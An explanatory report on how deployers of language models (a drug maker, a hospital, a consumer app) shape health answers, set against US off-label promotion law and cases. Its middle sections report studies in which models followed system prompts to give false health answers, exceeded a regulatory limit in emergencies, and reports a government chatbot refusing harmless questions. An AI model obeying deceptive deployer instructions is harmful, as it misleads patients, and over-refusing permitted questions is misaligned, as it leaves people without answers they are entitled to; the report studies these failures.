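# Should limits on an AI model's health statements depend on who deploys it?

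## What changes when a drug company, a hospital or an app deploys the same model?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to text. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models and rent them to other organizations that build products on them. A drug company, a hospital and a health app maker can all rent the same model and offer it to patients under their own names. US law has long treated statements about medicines differently depending on who is speaking. For example, a doctor may recommend a use of a drug that the drug's manufacturer may not promote. It is unclear whether limits on a model's answers should also depend on who deploys it, since all three products may use the same model.

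### From the question to the answer

The *model developer* is the company that trains the model. The *deployer* is the organization that offers the model to people in its own product. Anthropic's documents use "operator" for this role, and OpenAI's usually use "developer", which is easy to confuse with the model developer. The *user* is the person who types the question. The *system prompt* is the instructions that the deployer gives the model before the conversation starts, which users usually cannot see. One company can hold two of these roles. For example, OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT.

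Suppose a patient types a question into a chat window on a hospital's website. The hospital's software combines the question with other text before sending it to the model. The system prompt comes first, then any earlier messages from the conversation, sometimes documents such as the patient's medication list or a page of prescribing information, and finally the question. The model receives all of this as one long text, usually on computers that belong to the model developer or a cloud company. It generates its answer a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it, including the system prompt. The hospital's software then receives the answer and may add a warning or block it before the patient reads anything.

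A deployer can change a model's answers through the system prompt, without retraining the model. A drug company might confine the assistant to the official prescribing information and have it send all other questions to a doctor. A hospital might instruct it to check the medication list first and to pass urgent symptoms to a nurse. A company with a consumer app might ask for short, friendly replies and leave the medical content to whatever the model learned in training. The model developer has the same influence in each case, because it trained the model and sets the usage policy that every deployer accepts with the service.

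### Approval and off-label use

In the United States, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must submit clinical data showing that the drug is safe and works for its intended use. A safe drug can still have side effects. According to FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, written for patients, "safe" means that FDA has judged the drug's benefits for a particular use to outweigh its risks. Approval therefore applies to a drug for a particular use. The approved label, written mainly for health professionals, lists the conditions the drug treats, the doses and the risks.

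Any use of a drug outside its label is off-label. A doctor might prescribe a cancer drug for a type of cancer not on the label, or two tablets a day when the label specifies one. This is legal and common. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* says that more than half of all cancer-drug use is off-label, and explains that FDA regulates drugs but has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine.

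An off-label use is one for which FDA has not found the drug safe and effective. Patients can learn much less from the term about whether the drug works, because some off-label uses are supported by good trials and others mostly by habit. FDA warns in a fact sheet on the promotion of unapproved uses that doctors have widely adopted treatments that later proved ineffective or unsafe.

### A question about semaglutide and alcohol

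Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that affects blood sugar and appetite. Novo Nordisk sells the drug as Ozempic for type 2 diabetes and as Wegovy for obesity. A patient who injects Ozempic for diabetes and drinks more alcohol than they would like might ask an AI assistant whether the drug would also help them drink less.

The approved label covers the patient's prescription but not the second purpose they ask about. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Ozempic injection, revised in May 2026, lists three uses, all in adults with type 2 diabetes: to control blood sugar; to lower the risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death in people who already have cardiovascular disease; and to slow kidney decline in people with chronic kidney disease. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Gets U.S. Approval For Higher Dose Ozempic Pill* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Novo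 Nordisk announced the approval of a stronger Ozempic tablet, again for blood sugar and cardiovascular risk.

Researchers have nonetheless tested that purpose in randomized trials, which assign participants by chance to the drug or to a placebo. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, recruited 48 adults who had the disorder, meaning they could not control their drinking despite the harm it did, and who were not seeking treatment. For nine weeks, half received weekly low-dose semaglutide injections (0.25 mg for four weeks, then 0.5 mg) and half received a placebo. The main test took place in a laboratory, before treatment and again after eight weeks. Participants sat with their favorite drink, could earn money by holding off for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they pleased. Those on semaglutide drank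 less and had a lower peak of alcohol on the breath, and these effects were medium to large. Only 25 people supplied complete data for this comparison, partly because some chose not to drink at all. In daily life, participants on semaglutide had weaker cravings and fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on just as many days, and their average number of drinks per calendar day did not fall significantly compared with placebo.

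In a later, longer trial in Copenhagen, *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) enrolled 108 adults who had both alcohol use disorder and obesity and wanted treatment. The researchers offered everyone cognitive behavioral therapy, and for 26 weeks they also gave half the participants semaglutide, at up to 2.4 mg a week, and the other half a placebo. They counted heavy drinking days, defined as at least 60 grams of alcohol for men or 48 for women. Participants started with about 17 such days in 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 points with placebo, or roughly 12 days a month against 8. After adjustment for each person's starting level, the difference was 13.7 points, about four days a month. Nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the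 placebo group.

The reliability of these figures depends partly on how accurately participants reported their own drinking. A blood marker of alcohol intake fell in the semaglutide group, which supports the main result, but it did not change in the placebo group, even though those participants also reported drinking much less. Five of the 14 people who dropped out of the placebo group did so because of a prescription for semaglutide, so some may have guessed that they were not getting the drug. Klausen and colleagues estimate that doctors would need to treat about four people with semaglutide for one more of them to drop two levels on the World Health Organization's scale of drinking risk, compared with seven or more for the approved medicines. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 30, so the comparison is weak evidence that semaglutide works better.

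In the third semaglutide trial, Joseph Schacht and colleagues at the University of Colorado gave 50 adults with moderate or severe alcohol use disorder either semaglutide tablets or a placebo for eight weeks. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that the drug failed on the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, craving in response to alcohol cues in a laboratory. It did reduce heavy drinking days, drinks per drinking day and everyday craving. Participants on placebo were more likely than those on semaglutide to guess their group correctly, and the researchers call the results hypothesis-generating.

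Official summaries of these trials are less precise than the trials themselves. *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health's account of the Copenhagen study, reports a fall of 41.1 percentage points in heavy drinking days as a "41.1% reduction", when the relative fall was about 70%. The University of Colorado's announcement, *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (Kelley, 2026), leads with the reductions and says of the failed main test that "not all measures changed in controlled laboratory settings". An assistant that draws on press releases will repeat such slips, whoever deploys it.

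Both injection trials are also hard to apply to the patient in the example, because they excluded people with a history of diabetes and the Copenhagen target dose of 2.4 mg is above the 2 mg maximum on the Ozempic label. The closest evidence for people with diabetes comes from medical records. *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder* (Wang, Volkow and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with obesity who took semaglutide with others who took different weight-loss drugs, and found a 50% to 56% lower risk of a new or recurring alcohol use disorder over 12 months. It found a similar pattern among 598,803 patients with type 2 diabetes. Such records cannot rule out that the patients who received semaglutide differed from the rest in other ways.

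In their editorial comparing the trials, *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, Singh and Das (2026) conclude that the drug seems to reduce heavy drinking more than it produces abstinence. No randomized trial has shown that the benefit lasts after treatment stops, or that it prevents hospital stays or deaths. When alcohol use disorder is the only reason to prescribe the drug, they would leave prescribing to specialists and clinical trials. If a patient already has another good reason to take it, such as diabetes, they advise doctors to say it may also reduce drinking, without promising that it will.

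The trials so far don't support giving this patient a plain yes or no, but better evidence is coming. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (2026) began recruiting in August for a 24-week trial with more than 600 veterans at 18 medical centers, and strongly discouraged people from medicating themselves in the meantime. Novo Nordisk also has a stake in the answer. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, a review, lists a company trial of semaglutide and two other compounds in 270 people with alcohol-related liver disease, with alcohol consumption among its main outcomes.

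### The three deployers

In the example, the patient asks three assistants built on the same model the same question. The consumer app makes its money from subscriptions and sells no medicine.

| | Drug maker | Hospital | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sells | Semaglutide | Medical care | Subscriptions |
| Whom it serves | People who take its drug or are considering it | Its own patients | Anyone who signs up |
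| What it knows about the patient | What the patient types | Diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, if the assistant can read the record | What the user types or chooses to upload |
| Who answers for errors | The company, to FDA for its claims and to injured patients in court | The hospital and its clinicians, through malpractice law and licensing | The app company, mainly under consumer protection and product liability law |

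Novo Nordisk knows more about semaglutide than the hospital or the app company does, but it is also the one that earns money if the patient decides to stay on the drug. It has no commercial reason to mention disulfiram, acamprosate or naltrexone, the three medicines the FDA has approved for alcohol use disorder. The hospital gains little from which drug the patient takes, though it may be quick to suggest an appointment. The app company wants the user to come back. If it also sold semaglutide prescriptions, as some telehealth companies do, its interest would be much closer to Novo Nordisk's.

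What the deployer knows about the patient directly affects safety. Singh and Das point out that semaglutide combined with insulin or a sulfonylurea, another common diabetes medicine, raises the risk of dangerously low blood sugar when drinking and meals are irregular. They also stress that semaglutide does not treat alcohol withdrawal, which can be a medical emergency when a heavy drinker stops suddenly. A hospital assistant with access to the record can see whether the patient takes insulin, while a drug company's assistant or an app has to ask. But an app may sometimes know more than the hospital, because a patient may tell an anonymous app how much they really drink and never tell their doctor.

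Real products of each kind exist, although the Novo Nordisk assistant in the example is hypothetical. In 2024 Pfizer introduced Health Answers by Pfizer, a public tool that uses generative AI to answer general health questions. In August 2025 Epic, whose records software many US hospitals use, announced Emmie, an assistant for its patient portal. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets consumers connect their medical records and wellness apps, and a separate version of ChatGPT for hospitals and their staff.

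### Law, company policy and the patient's interest

Disputes over what an assistant may tell this patient often mix three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is what the law requires, which depends on statutes, regulations and court decisions, and may differ between Novo Nordisk and the hospital even for the same sentence about semaglutide and drinking. The second is what a model developer should allow, which is a matter of company policy. Anthropic or OpenAI could forbid deployers things that the law permits, or leave the subject to the deployers and their lawyers. The third is what would be best for the patient, which depends on the medical facts and on how people use the information, for instance whether they respond to news of the Copenhagen trial by seeing their doctor or by raising their own dose.

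An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Novo Nordisk's assistant might stay within the law by declining to discuss alcohol, but the patient might then never learn that there are approved treatments for their drinking. The hospital's assistant could lawfully describe the trials but harm a patient on insulin by leaving out the risk of low blood sugar.

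## How much can a deployer change what a model says about health?

Model developers publish rules about what a deployer may tell a model to do. Models do not always follow those rules or the deployer's instructions, so finding out how much control a deployer has in practice requires experiments.

### The order of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, describe how the companies' models should behave. Both companies publish these documents and use them in training. Each document ranks the parties who can give the model instructions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the order as the platform (OpenAI itself), then the developer, then the user, where "developer" means the deployer. If a hospital's system prompt limits the assistant to questions about appointments and a patient tells it to ignore this limit, the model should keep to the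 hospital's limit under either company's ranking.

OpenAI applies the ranking separately to each rule in the Model Spec. Nobody can override the highest-level rules. A deployer can switch off developer-level rules, and a user can switch off lower ones unless the deployer has decided otherwise. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey deployers and users except when an instruction falls into certain harmful categories, such as a request for self-harm instructions. For those instructions, the model should refuse or give only the safe part of the answer.

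*Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants models to follow the chain of command even when they expect to do more good by departing from it, or when some people might disagree with the result. If a drug company tells its assistant to discuss only its own products, the model should generally comply, even if a patient would benefit from hearing about another company's.

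Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares the deployer to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an unusual or restrictive instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even if the deployer doesn't state it. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the deployer gets. Claude should trust users somewhat less than deployers by default, but a deployer can raise that trust, for example by telling Claude that the users are nurses.

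Google sets its limits mainly through contracts. In 2025, its additional terms for the Gemini API, the service that gives deployers access to its models, barred deployers from using it in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI also forbids deceiving people with misleading claims about harmful health practices. These contracts bind the deployer but don't change the model, which may still give medical advice if a deployer instructs it to in a system prompt.

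### What a deployer may narrow, widen or not remove

Deployers have more freedom to narrow an assistant's answers than to widen them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic try to stop deployers from removing a few protections. The table applies the two companies' rules to instructions a deployer might write for the semaglutide example.

| Instruction in the system prompt | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's rules (2025) |
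|---|---|---|
| Discuss only the Ozempic label | Claude should comply, but tell patients that it can't help with other topics | The model should comply |
| Give nurses detailed advice on doses | Claude should comply if the setting makes the request plausible | The model should comply, because deployers can change the default against tailored medical advice |
| Never mention emergency services | Claude should disregard this when a life is at risk | OpenAI promises access to safety-critical information in ChatGPT, and encourages other deployers to provide it |
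| Tell patients that no medicine is approved for alcohol use disorder | Claude should refuse | Honesty is the model's default, and the usage policies forbid deployers to deceive people |

The two companies differ most on emergencies. Anthropic wants Claude to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever the deployer says. OpenAI also wants its models to try to prevent imminent harm, but its firm promise of easy access to trustworthy safety information covers only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages deployers to follow the same principle but does not require it, saying it may not make sense in every product. Suppose the patient in the example has suddenly stopped drinking and is now shaking and confused. They may need emergency care for withdrawal. If the deployer had told the assistant to discuss only Ozempic, Anthropic's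 rules would protect the patient more clearly than OpenAI's.

Omissions are harder to judge than false statements. If a patient asks about treating alcohol use disorder, an assistant that says it can discuss only Ozempic (semaglutide) leaves them free to ask elsewhere. If it describes the semaglutide trials but leaves out naltrexone, which is approved for the disorder, every sentence could be true and the patient could still think semaglutide is the only option. Anthropic counts selective emphasis as deception, so this answer would break its rules. But Claude would have to notice that the system prompt was making its answer misleading, which could be hard because the prompt might never mention naltrexone.

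Anthropic's usage policy also requires deployers that offer medical guidance to consumers to disclose that they use AI and to have a qualified professional review the output before consumers see it. These requirements do not apply to products for other businesses, or to wellness advice on subjects such as sleep and nutrition. A hospital could therefore give its doctors an assistant more easily than an app company could offer the same one to patients. Professional review is also hard to provide in a live chat, where patients expect a reply within seconds, so an app company has a reason to call its product a wellness service.

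PBS's *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both tell consumers not to use their chatbots to diagnose conditions, but say they can use them to explain test results or prepare for a doctor's visit. Many questions fall between diagnosis and explanation. A patient who asks whether Ozempic will help them drink less, for example, wants an explanation of the research and probably also wants to know what to do.

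### OpenAI's October 2025 wording on medical advice

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policies, and news reports soon claimed that ChatGPT would no longer give medical advice. *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, similarly says the update prohibits individuals from using ChatGPT and other OpenAI platforms to provide medical advice.

The policy forbids providing "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A hospital whose clinicians supervise the assistant can meet that condition. The rule also restricts people who provide advice, so it is hard to read it as forbidding patients to ask about their own prescriptions.

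Before the October revision, OpenAI's policy already barred companies that built products on its models from giving tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the company disclosed its use of AI. The revision merged separate lists of rules into one that covered all OpenAI products, so similar wording then applied to ordinary ChatGPT users.

Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, responded to the reports by saying that the terms had not changed in this respect and that the model behaved as before. This is the company's own account, and a before-and-after test with the same questions would be stronger evidence. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health about ten weeks later, which would be odd if it had just stopped its chatbot from discussing medicine.

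The policy doesn't define "appropriate involvement", which makes the phrase difficult for deployers to apply. A consumer app might employ one doctor to approve its system prompt, while a hospital might have a nurse read every conversation that mentions chest pain. OpenAI would have to decide whether each arrangement is enough.

### How models respond to deployers' instructions

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep a model within a regulatory limit. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to give only the kind of clinical decision support that FDA does not treat as a medical device. Such software, roughly, gives health professionals information they can check for themselves and does not direct care in an emergency. The researchers then asked the models for advice in scripted cases. Both models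 stayed within the limit in questions about preventive care. In time-critical emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's exceeded the limit, for example by recommending a specific treatment.

A regulator might call this a failure of control, but a patient might prefer it to a model that kept strictly to the limit and withheld useful first aid. A model could also have told the user only to call an ambulance, which would have satisfied both the instruction and the developers' rules on emergencies. The models gave more advice than that, some of it suitable only for trained clinicians. The experiment shows that an instruction that works for routine questions may fail in emergencies. It covered only two models and a small set of scripted cases, so it gives little idea of how often that would happen with real users.

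The opposite problem is that a model may follow an instruction it should refuse. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion Into Health Disinformation Chatbots*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five models system prompts that told them to answer health questions falsely, then asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were false. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times out of 20.

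The developers' policies forbade this kind of use, but four of the models complied without resistance. At least in these models, the rules that a deployer supposedly cannot override therefore depended on the deployer being honest or the developer catching the abuse. Claude's lower rate suggests that training can make a large difference. The researchers tested blatant deception, which should be the easiest kind for a model to recognize. A drug company is much more likely to ask for favorable emphasis than for lies, and the results do not show how the models would have handled that subtler request.

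In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) used a limit closer to one a hospital might write. They used a system prompt to tell four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) to focus on clinical considerations. Each model then said how strongly it would prioritize each of two patients for a treatment. Both patients would benefit equally if the treatment worked, but the chance of success was 85% for Person A and either 82.5% or 78.75% for Person B. After the model answered, the researchers asked again, adding one sentence that contrasted the patients' income, sex, caring duties or another social characteristic.

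The clinical facts stayed the same, so a model that used only clinical factors would have had no reason to change its answer. The models did change their answers, mainly in response to a few characteristics, and those related to wealth, race and caregiving had the largest effects. However, the researchers introduced the extra sentence as "additional information", which could have prompted the models to use it. They also never tested the models without the instruction to focus on clinical factors, so it may have reduced the effect without removing it.

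Conversation history also affected the models' answers. In separate runs, Gibson and colleagues gave the models the extra sentence without showing them their own first answer. They compared the two set-ups for each combination of four models and eight characteristics, and found a statistically significant difference in 16 of the 32 comparisons. Seeing the earlier answer produced a larger shift toward Person B in 11 of those 16 and a smaller one in the other five. A deployer that tests its assistant only with single questions could miss such effects.

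A patient's statements can also outweigh the medical evidence. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave models 40 cases in which the patient's account contradicted the clinical findings. GPT-5 reversed 27% of the judgments it had got right without the contradiction, and DeepSeek reversed 6%. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis when the patient firmly denied drinking. A hospital that connects its assistant to patients' records, partly to catch such contradictions, can't assume the model will give the records enough weight.

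Deployers can also change some models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on chosen examples. Shen and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on medical text. When contradicted, the fine-tuned version reversed 50% of its correct judgments (14 of 28), compared with 27% for the original. This result comes from one small model and one round of fine-tuning, but it suggests that medical training may not make a model steadier.

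### Disclaimers and emergencies

A deployer can also lose a safeguard without changing its own instructions. In *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models released over several years and counted how many answers included a medical disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor. For questions, the rate fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to just under 1% for 2025 models. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

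These figures describe models' default behavior, so they do not show whether newer models would add a disclaimer if a deployer asked for one. A hospital that relied on the default would have lost most of its disclaimers by switching to a newer model. It could avoid this by having its own software display a fixed notice next to the model's answers. The study also did not test whether disclaimers change what patients do, and people may soon stop reading a notice that appears with every answer.

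Emergency referral matters more than a disclaimer, and a fixed notice cannot fully replace it because the assistant first has to recognize the emergency. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in ChatGPT Health with 60 cases written by clinicians, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that the assistant rated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were. It did well on textbook emergencies, but it failed to send a hypothetical patient to the emergency department when the patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and was close to respiratory failure.

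OpenAI both developed the model and deployed the product, so no outside deployer had told the assistant to play down emergencies. A rule against deployers removing emergency referrals would not have helped these patients. In real conversations, unlike in these written cases, the assistant could ask further questions and the patient could leave out important symptoms, so the rate among actual users could be higher or lower.

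### The America.gov chatbot

In September 2026, the US government became a deployer when it launched America.gov, a public chatbot that answers questions using about 29,000 government websites. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that it runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, from Elon Musk's company. The government promises that the chatbot will answer only from official government sources. This limit is similar to a drug company's decision to confine its assistant to the approved label.

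In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, describes asking the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. She found that it got some things right and others wrong. She points out that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who has long criticized vaccines. One of those agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), changed its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025 to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, even though large studies have found no link. A chatbot that follows official sources exactly will repeat their errors, so a deployer can change its health answers by choosing or editing the sources, without touching the system prompt.

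Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the government's chatbot also rejected President Trump's claim that the United States required 72 "jabs" for children. The chatbot explained that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections.

Some of the chatbot's limits changed within hours. Stan, citing the Associated Press, writes that it began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Legum found that it answered a question about grocery prices with official statistics on Tuesday morning, refused the question that afternoon, and was answering such questions again by the evening. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that some users got answers and others got refusals. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times,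 2026) reports that the chatbot kept contradicting other claims by Trump even after it pulled back.

The refusal about grocery prices is an example of over-refusal, in which a limit blocks questions that the assistant could answer safely and well. Health assistants can easily have the same problem. Childhood vaccination is both a medical and a political subject, so a ban on politics could stop a parent from getting the vaccination schedule. If a drug company tells its assistant to avoid off-label uses, the assistant might refuse to explain what "off-label" means.

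These reports cannot show what caused any particular answer. Gounder had no access to the system prompt, and an error could have come from Gemini, Grok, the search through government websites, the websites themselves, or a filter that checks answers before users see them. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to ask the same model the same questions with and without the deployer's instructions, repeat each question many times, and decide in advance what counts as a correct answer. The health policy organization KFF had one employee ask three chatbots about 11 false health claims on three occasions in 2023 and 2024. KFF similarly warned that the answers reflected that person's experience and might differ by user, wording and software update.

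### How far a deployer can rely on a system prompt

A system prompt is a good way to set an assistant's subject, tone and usual level of detail, but it can't guarantee that the assistant will never say something, because training makes the model likely but not certain to put the deployer's instructions ahead of the patient's messages. A drug company that could face legal trouble over a single sentence about alcohol would need other safeguards as well. It could have separate software check each answer before the patient sees it, or give pre-written replies to questions about unapproved uses. Either safeguard would make the assistant more likely to refuse questions it should answer.

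The strongest experimental results come from models that companies have since replaced, including GPT-4 and Llama-3 in the study by Weissman and colleagues and all five models in the disinformation study. The percentages from these studies should not be used to predict how a current model will behave. Gibson and colleagues ran their tests more recently, between March and May 2026, but OpenAI has already replaced GPT-5.2 with newer models. Newer models may resist false instructions better, follow legitimate ones more closely, or both. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can show whether one model follows the rules better than the last, but a deployer still has to test its own system prompt and retest it whenever the model changes.

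None of these experiments varied the deployer. Researchers could test the deployer's effect directly by asking one current model the patient's question about semaglutide and alcohol under three realistic system prompts, one each for a drug company, a hospital and a consumer app. They would continue each conversation for several turns, include some patients with signs of withdrawal, and count both forbidden statements and needless refusals.

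## Why may a doctor recommend an unapproved use that the drug's maker may not promote?

In the semaglutide example, the doctor may tell the patient, based on the Copenhagen trial, that the drug could reduce their drinking. If Novo Nordisk gave the same advice, prosecutors could use it as evidence of a crime. Although no federal statute expressly forbids off-label promotion, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act restricts it by requiring a drug's labeling to cover every use its maker intends.

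### How a claim makes a drug misbranded

The Act governs how companies sell drugs and leaves doctors free to prescribe them off-label. Doctors answer mainly to state licensing boards and malpractice courts. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2021) notes that an off-label use may even be the standard of care, the treatment that other doctors would expect a competent colleague to choose.

Suppose Novo Nordisk tells patients that Ozempic reduces drinking. The claim is evidence that the company intends the drug for people with alcohol problems. The Act requires adequate directions for each intended use, but the Ozempic label has no dose, warnings or instructions for this one, and Novo Nordisk cannot add the use until FDA has reviewed the evidence. The drug is therefore misbranded, even though the injection pens are identical to those doctors prescribe for diabetes. Washington Legal Foundation's *The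 FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market* (2022) criticizes FDA's approach but also describes the offense as selling a drug without approved labeling for all its intended uses.

Shipping a misbranded drug across state lines is a crime even if the company did not mean to break the law, and a felony if it intended to defraud or mislead. A doctor who recommends an unapproved use to a patient does not commit this crime, because the doctor is not responsible for the drug's labeling. But if Novo Nordisk paid the same doctor to recommend the use to colleagues, the doctor would be speaking for the company, and the recommendation could count against it.

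### What counts as evidence of intended use

Section 201.128 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a drug's intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labeling, or of their representatives. FDA announced the rule's current wording in the Federal Register (2021). "Objective" means that FDA and the courts infer the intent from what the company says and does, and need not accept its own account. Under the rule, the evidence can be the company's "expressions" (such as labeling claims, advertising and "oral or written statements"), the product's "design or composition", or the "circumstances surrounding the distribution of the article".

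A company's knowledge that people use its drug "for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised" can also be evidence of the drug's intended use. However, FDA may not find a new intended use for an approved drug "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe it that way. Ropes & Gray explain that FDA and the Justice Department had taken this position in some earlier cases, but the regulation had never included it. Novo Nordisk therefore does not break the law merely by knowing that some doctors prescribe semaglutide to reduce drinking.

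The last part of the rule requires a distributor or seller that intends a different use from the manufacturer's to supply adequate labeling for that use. A telehealth app that sold semaglutide as a treatment for drinking could be subject to this requirement even if Novo Nordisk never mentioned alcohol.

Some companies and trade groups wanted FDA to count only promotional claims as evidence of a product's intended use. FDA refused, arguing in the Federal Register that sellers could then hide their purpose by making no claims or false ones. It cited a case in which people sold balloons of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, in the parking lot of a rock concert. They did not need to advertise, because buyers knew from the setting what the gas was for. In other cases, the evidence included marketing memoranda and statements made in training sessions. If Novo Nordisk instructed its assistant to bring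 up alcohol, the instruction would resemble those memoranda, even though patients would never see it.

Even a true claim can be evidence of a product's intended use. FDA describes a clinic operator who told clients that silicone injections would enlarge their buttocks. This may well have been true, but such injections can be fatal, and the claims helped to prove the intended use. By the same logic, a prosecutor could use an accurate summary of the Copenhagen trial against Novo Nordisk. Whether the First Amendment allows this is in dispute, especially since the decisions in *Caronia* (2012) and *Amarin* (2015). One answer from an assistant would probably not settle the question of intent, because FDA looks at all the evidence together, but thousands of similar answers would be much stronger evidence.

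### How the False Claims Act produced large settlements

Drug makers made their largest payments over off-label promotion in cases that combined misbranding charges with claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, generally pays for a drug only if FDA has approved the use or certain reference works support it. When a pharmacy bills Medicaid for any other use, it asks for money the government does not owe. If the maker's promotion led to the prescription, the government can sue the maker for causing a false claim, even though a doctor wrote the prescription and a pharmacy sent the bill. The maker can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can start these lawsuits and keep up to 30% of the proceeds.

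David Franklin, a scientist, brought the case that established this approach. In 1996 he worked for a few months at Parke-Davis, the division of Warner-Lambert that sold the epilepsy drug Neurontin (gabapentin). His job was to discuss science with doctors, but he said the company expected him to sell the drug for unapproved uses. A federal court in Massachusetts let his lawsuit go ahead in 2001. Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, settled in 2004, and Franklin received about $24.6 million.

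| | Warner-Lambert (2004) | Pfizer (2009) | GlaxoSmithKline (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main drugs | Neurontin | Bextra | Paxil and Wellbutrin |
| Approved uses at the time | Add-on treatment for epileptic seizures | Arthritis and menstrual pain | Paxil: depression and anxiety disorders in adults; Wellbutrin: depression |
| Promoted uses | Bipolar disorder, pain, migraine and others | Pain after surgery, and higher doses | Paxil: depression in children; Wellbutrin: weight loss, addiction and others |
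| Criminal fines and forfeiture | $240 million | $1.3 billion | $1 billion |
| Civil settlement | $190 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $430 million | $2.3 billion | $3 billion |

The sums Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline paid were not for off-label promotion alone. Pfizer's civil payment also covered three other drugs and alleged kickbacks to doctors. GlaxoSmithKline's total included penalties for failing to report safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia and a settlement over the prices it reported to Medicaid.

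The government accused all three companies of more than passing on accurate research. Warner-Lambert promoted Neurontin for bipolar disorder after a trial had found it no better than a placebo. According to the Justice Department, when a speaker at one event planned to make unfavorable remarks about the drug, the company planted people in the audience to ask questions that would bring out its benefits. Pfizer promoted Bextra for uses and doses that FDA had declined to approve because of safety concerns, and took the drug off the market in 2005. The government alleged that GlaxoSmithKline helped publish an article claiming that Paxil worked in depressed children, when the trial had failed to show this.

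These settlements are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a company whose assistant accurately described a good trial. Courts have rarely tested the government's theory, because most companies prefer to settle rather than risk a conviction that could bar them from selling to Medicare and Medicaid. The patient in the example would not create a false claim by staying on Ozempic, since they take it for diabetes. The risk would come from someone without diabetes who read a similar answer, asked a doctor for semaglutide to cut down on drinking, and had a public program pay for it. A drug company's assistant would usually leave a written record of the conversation, while Franklin's colleagues rarely left one when they visited a doctor.

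### Reasons for treating the maker and the doctor differently

FDA mainly argues that if a company could get a drug approved for one use and then advertise it for ten, it would have little reason to run trials for the other nine. FDA also argues in the Federal Register that punishing false claims after the sale is not enough, because some patients will already have taken an unsafe or useless treatment.

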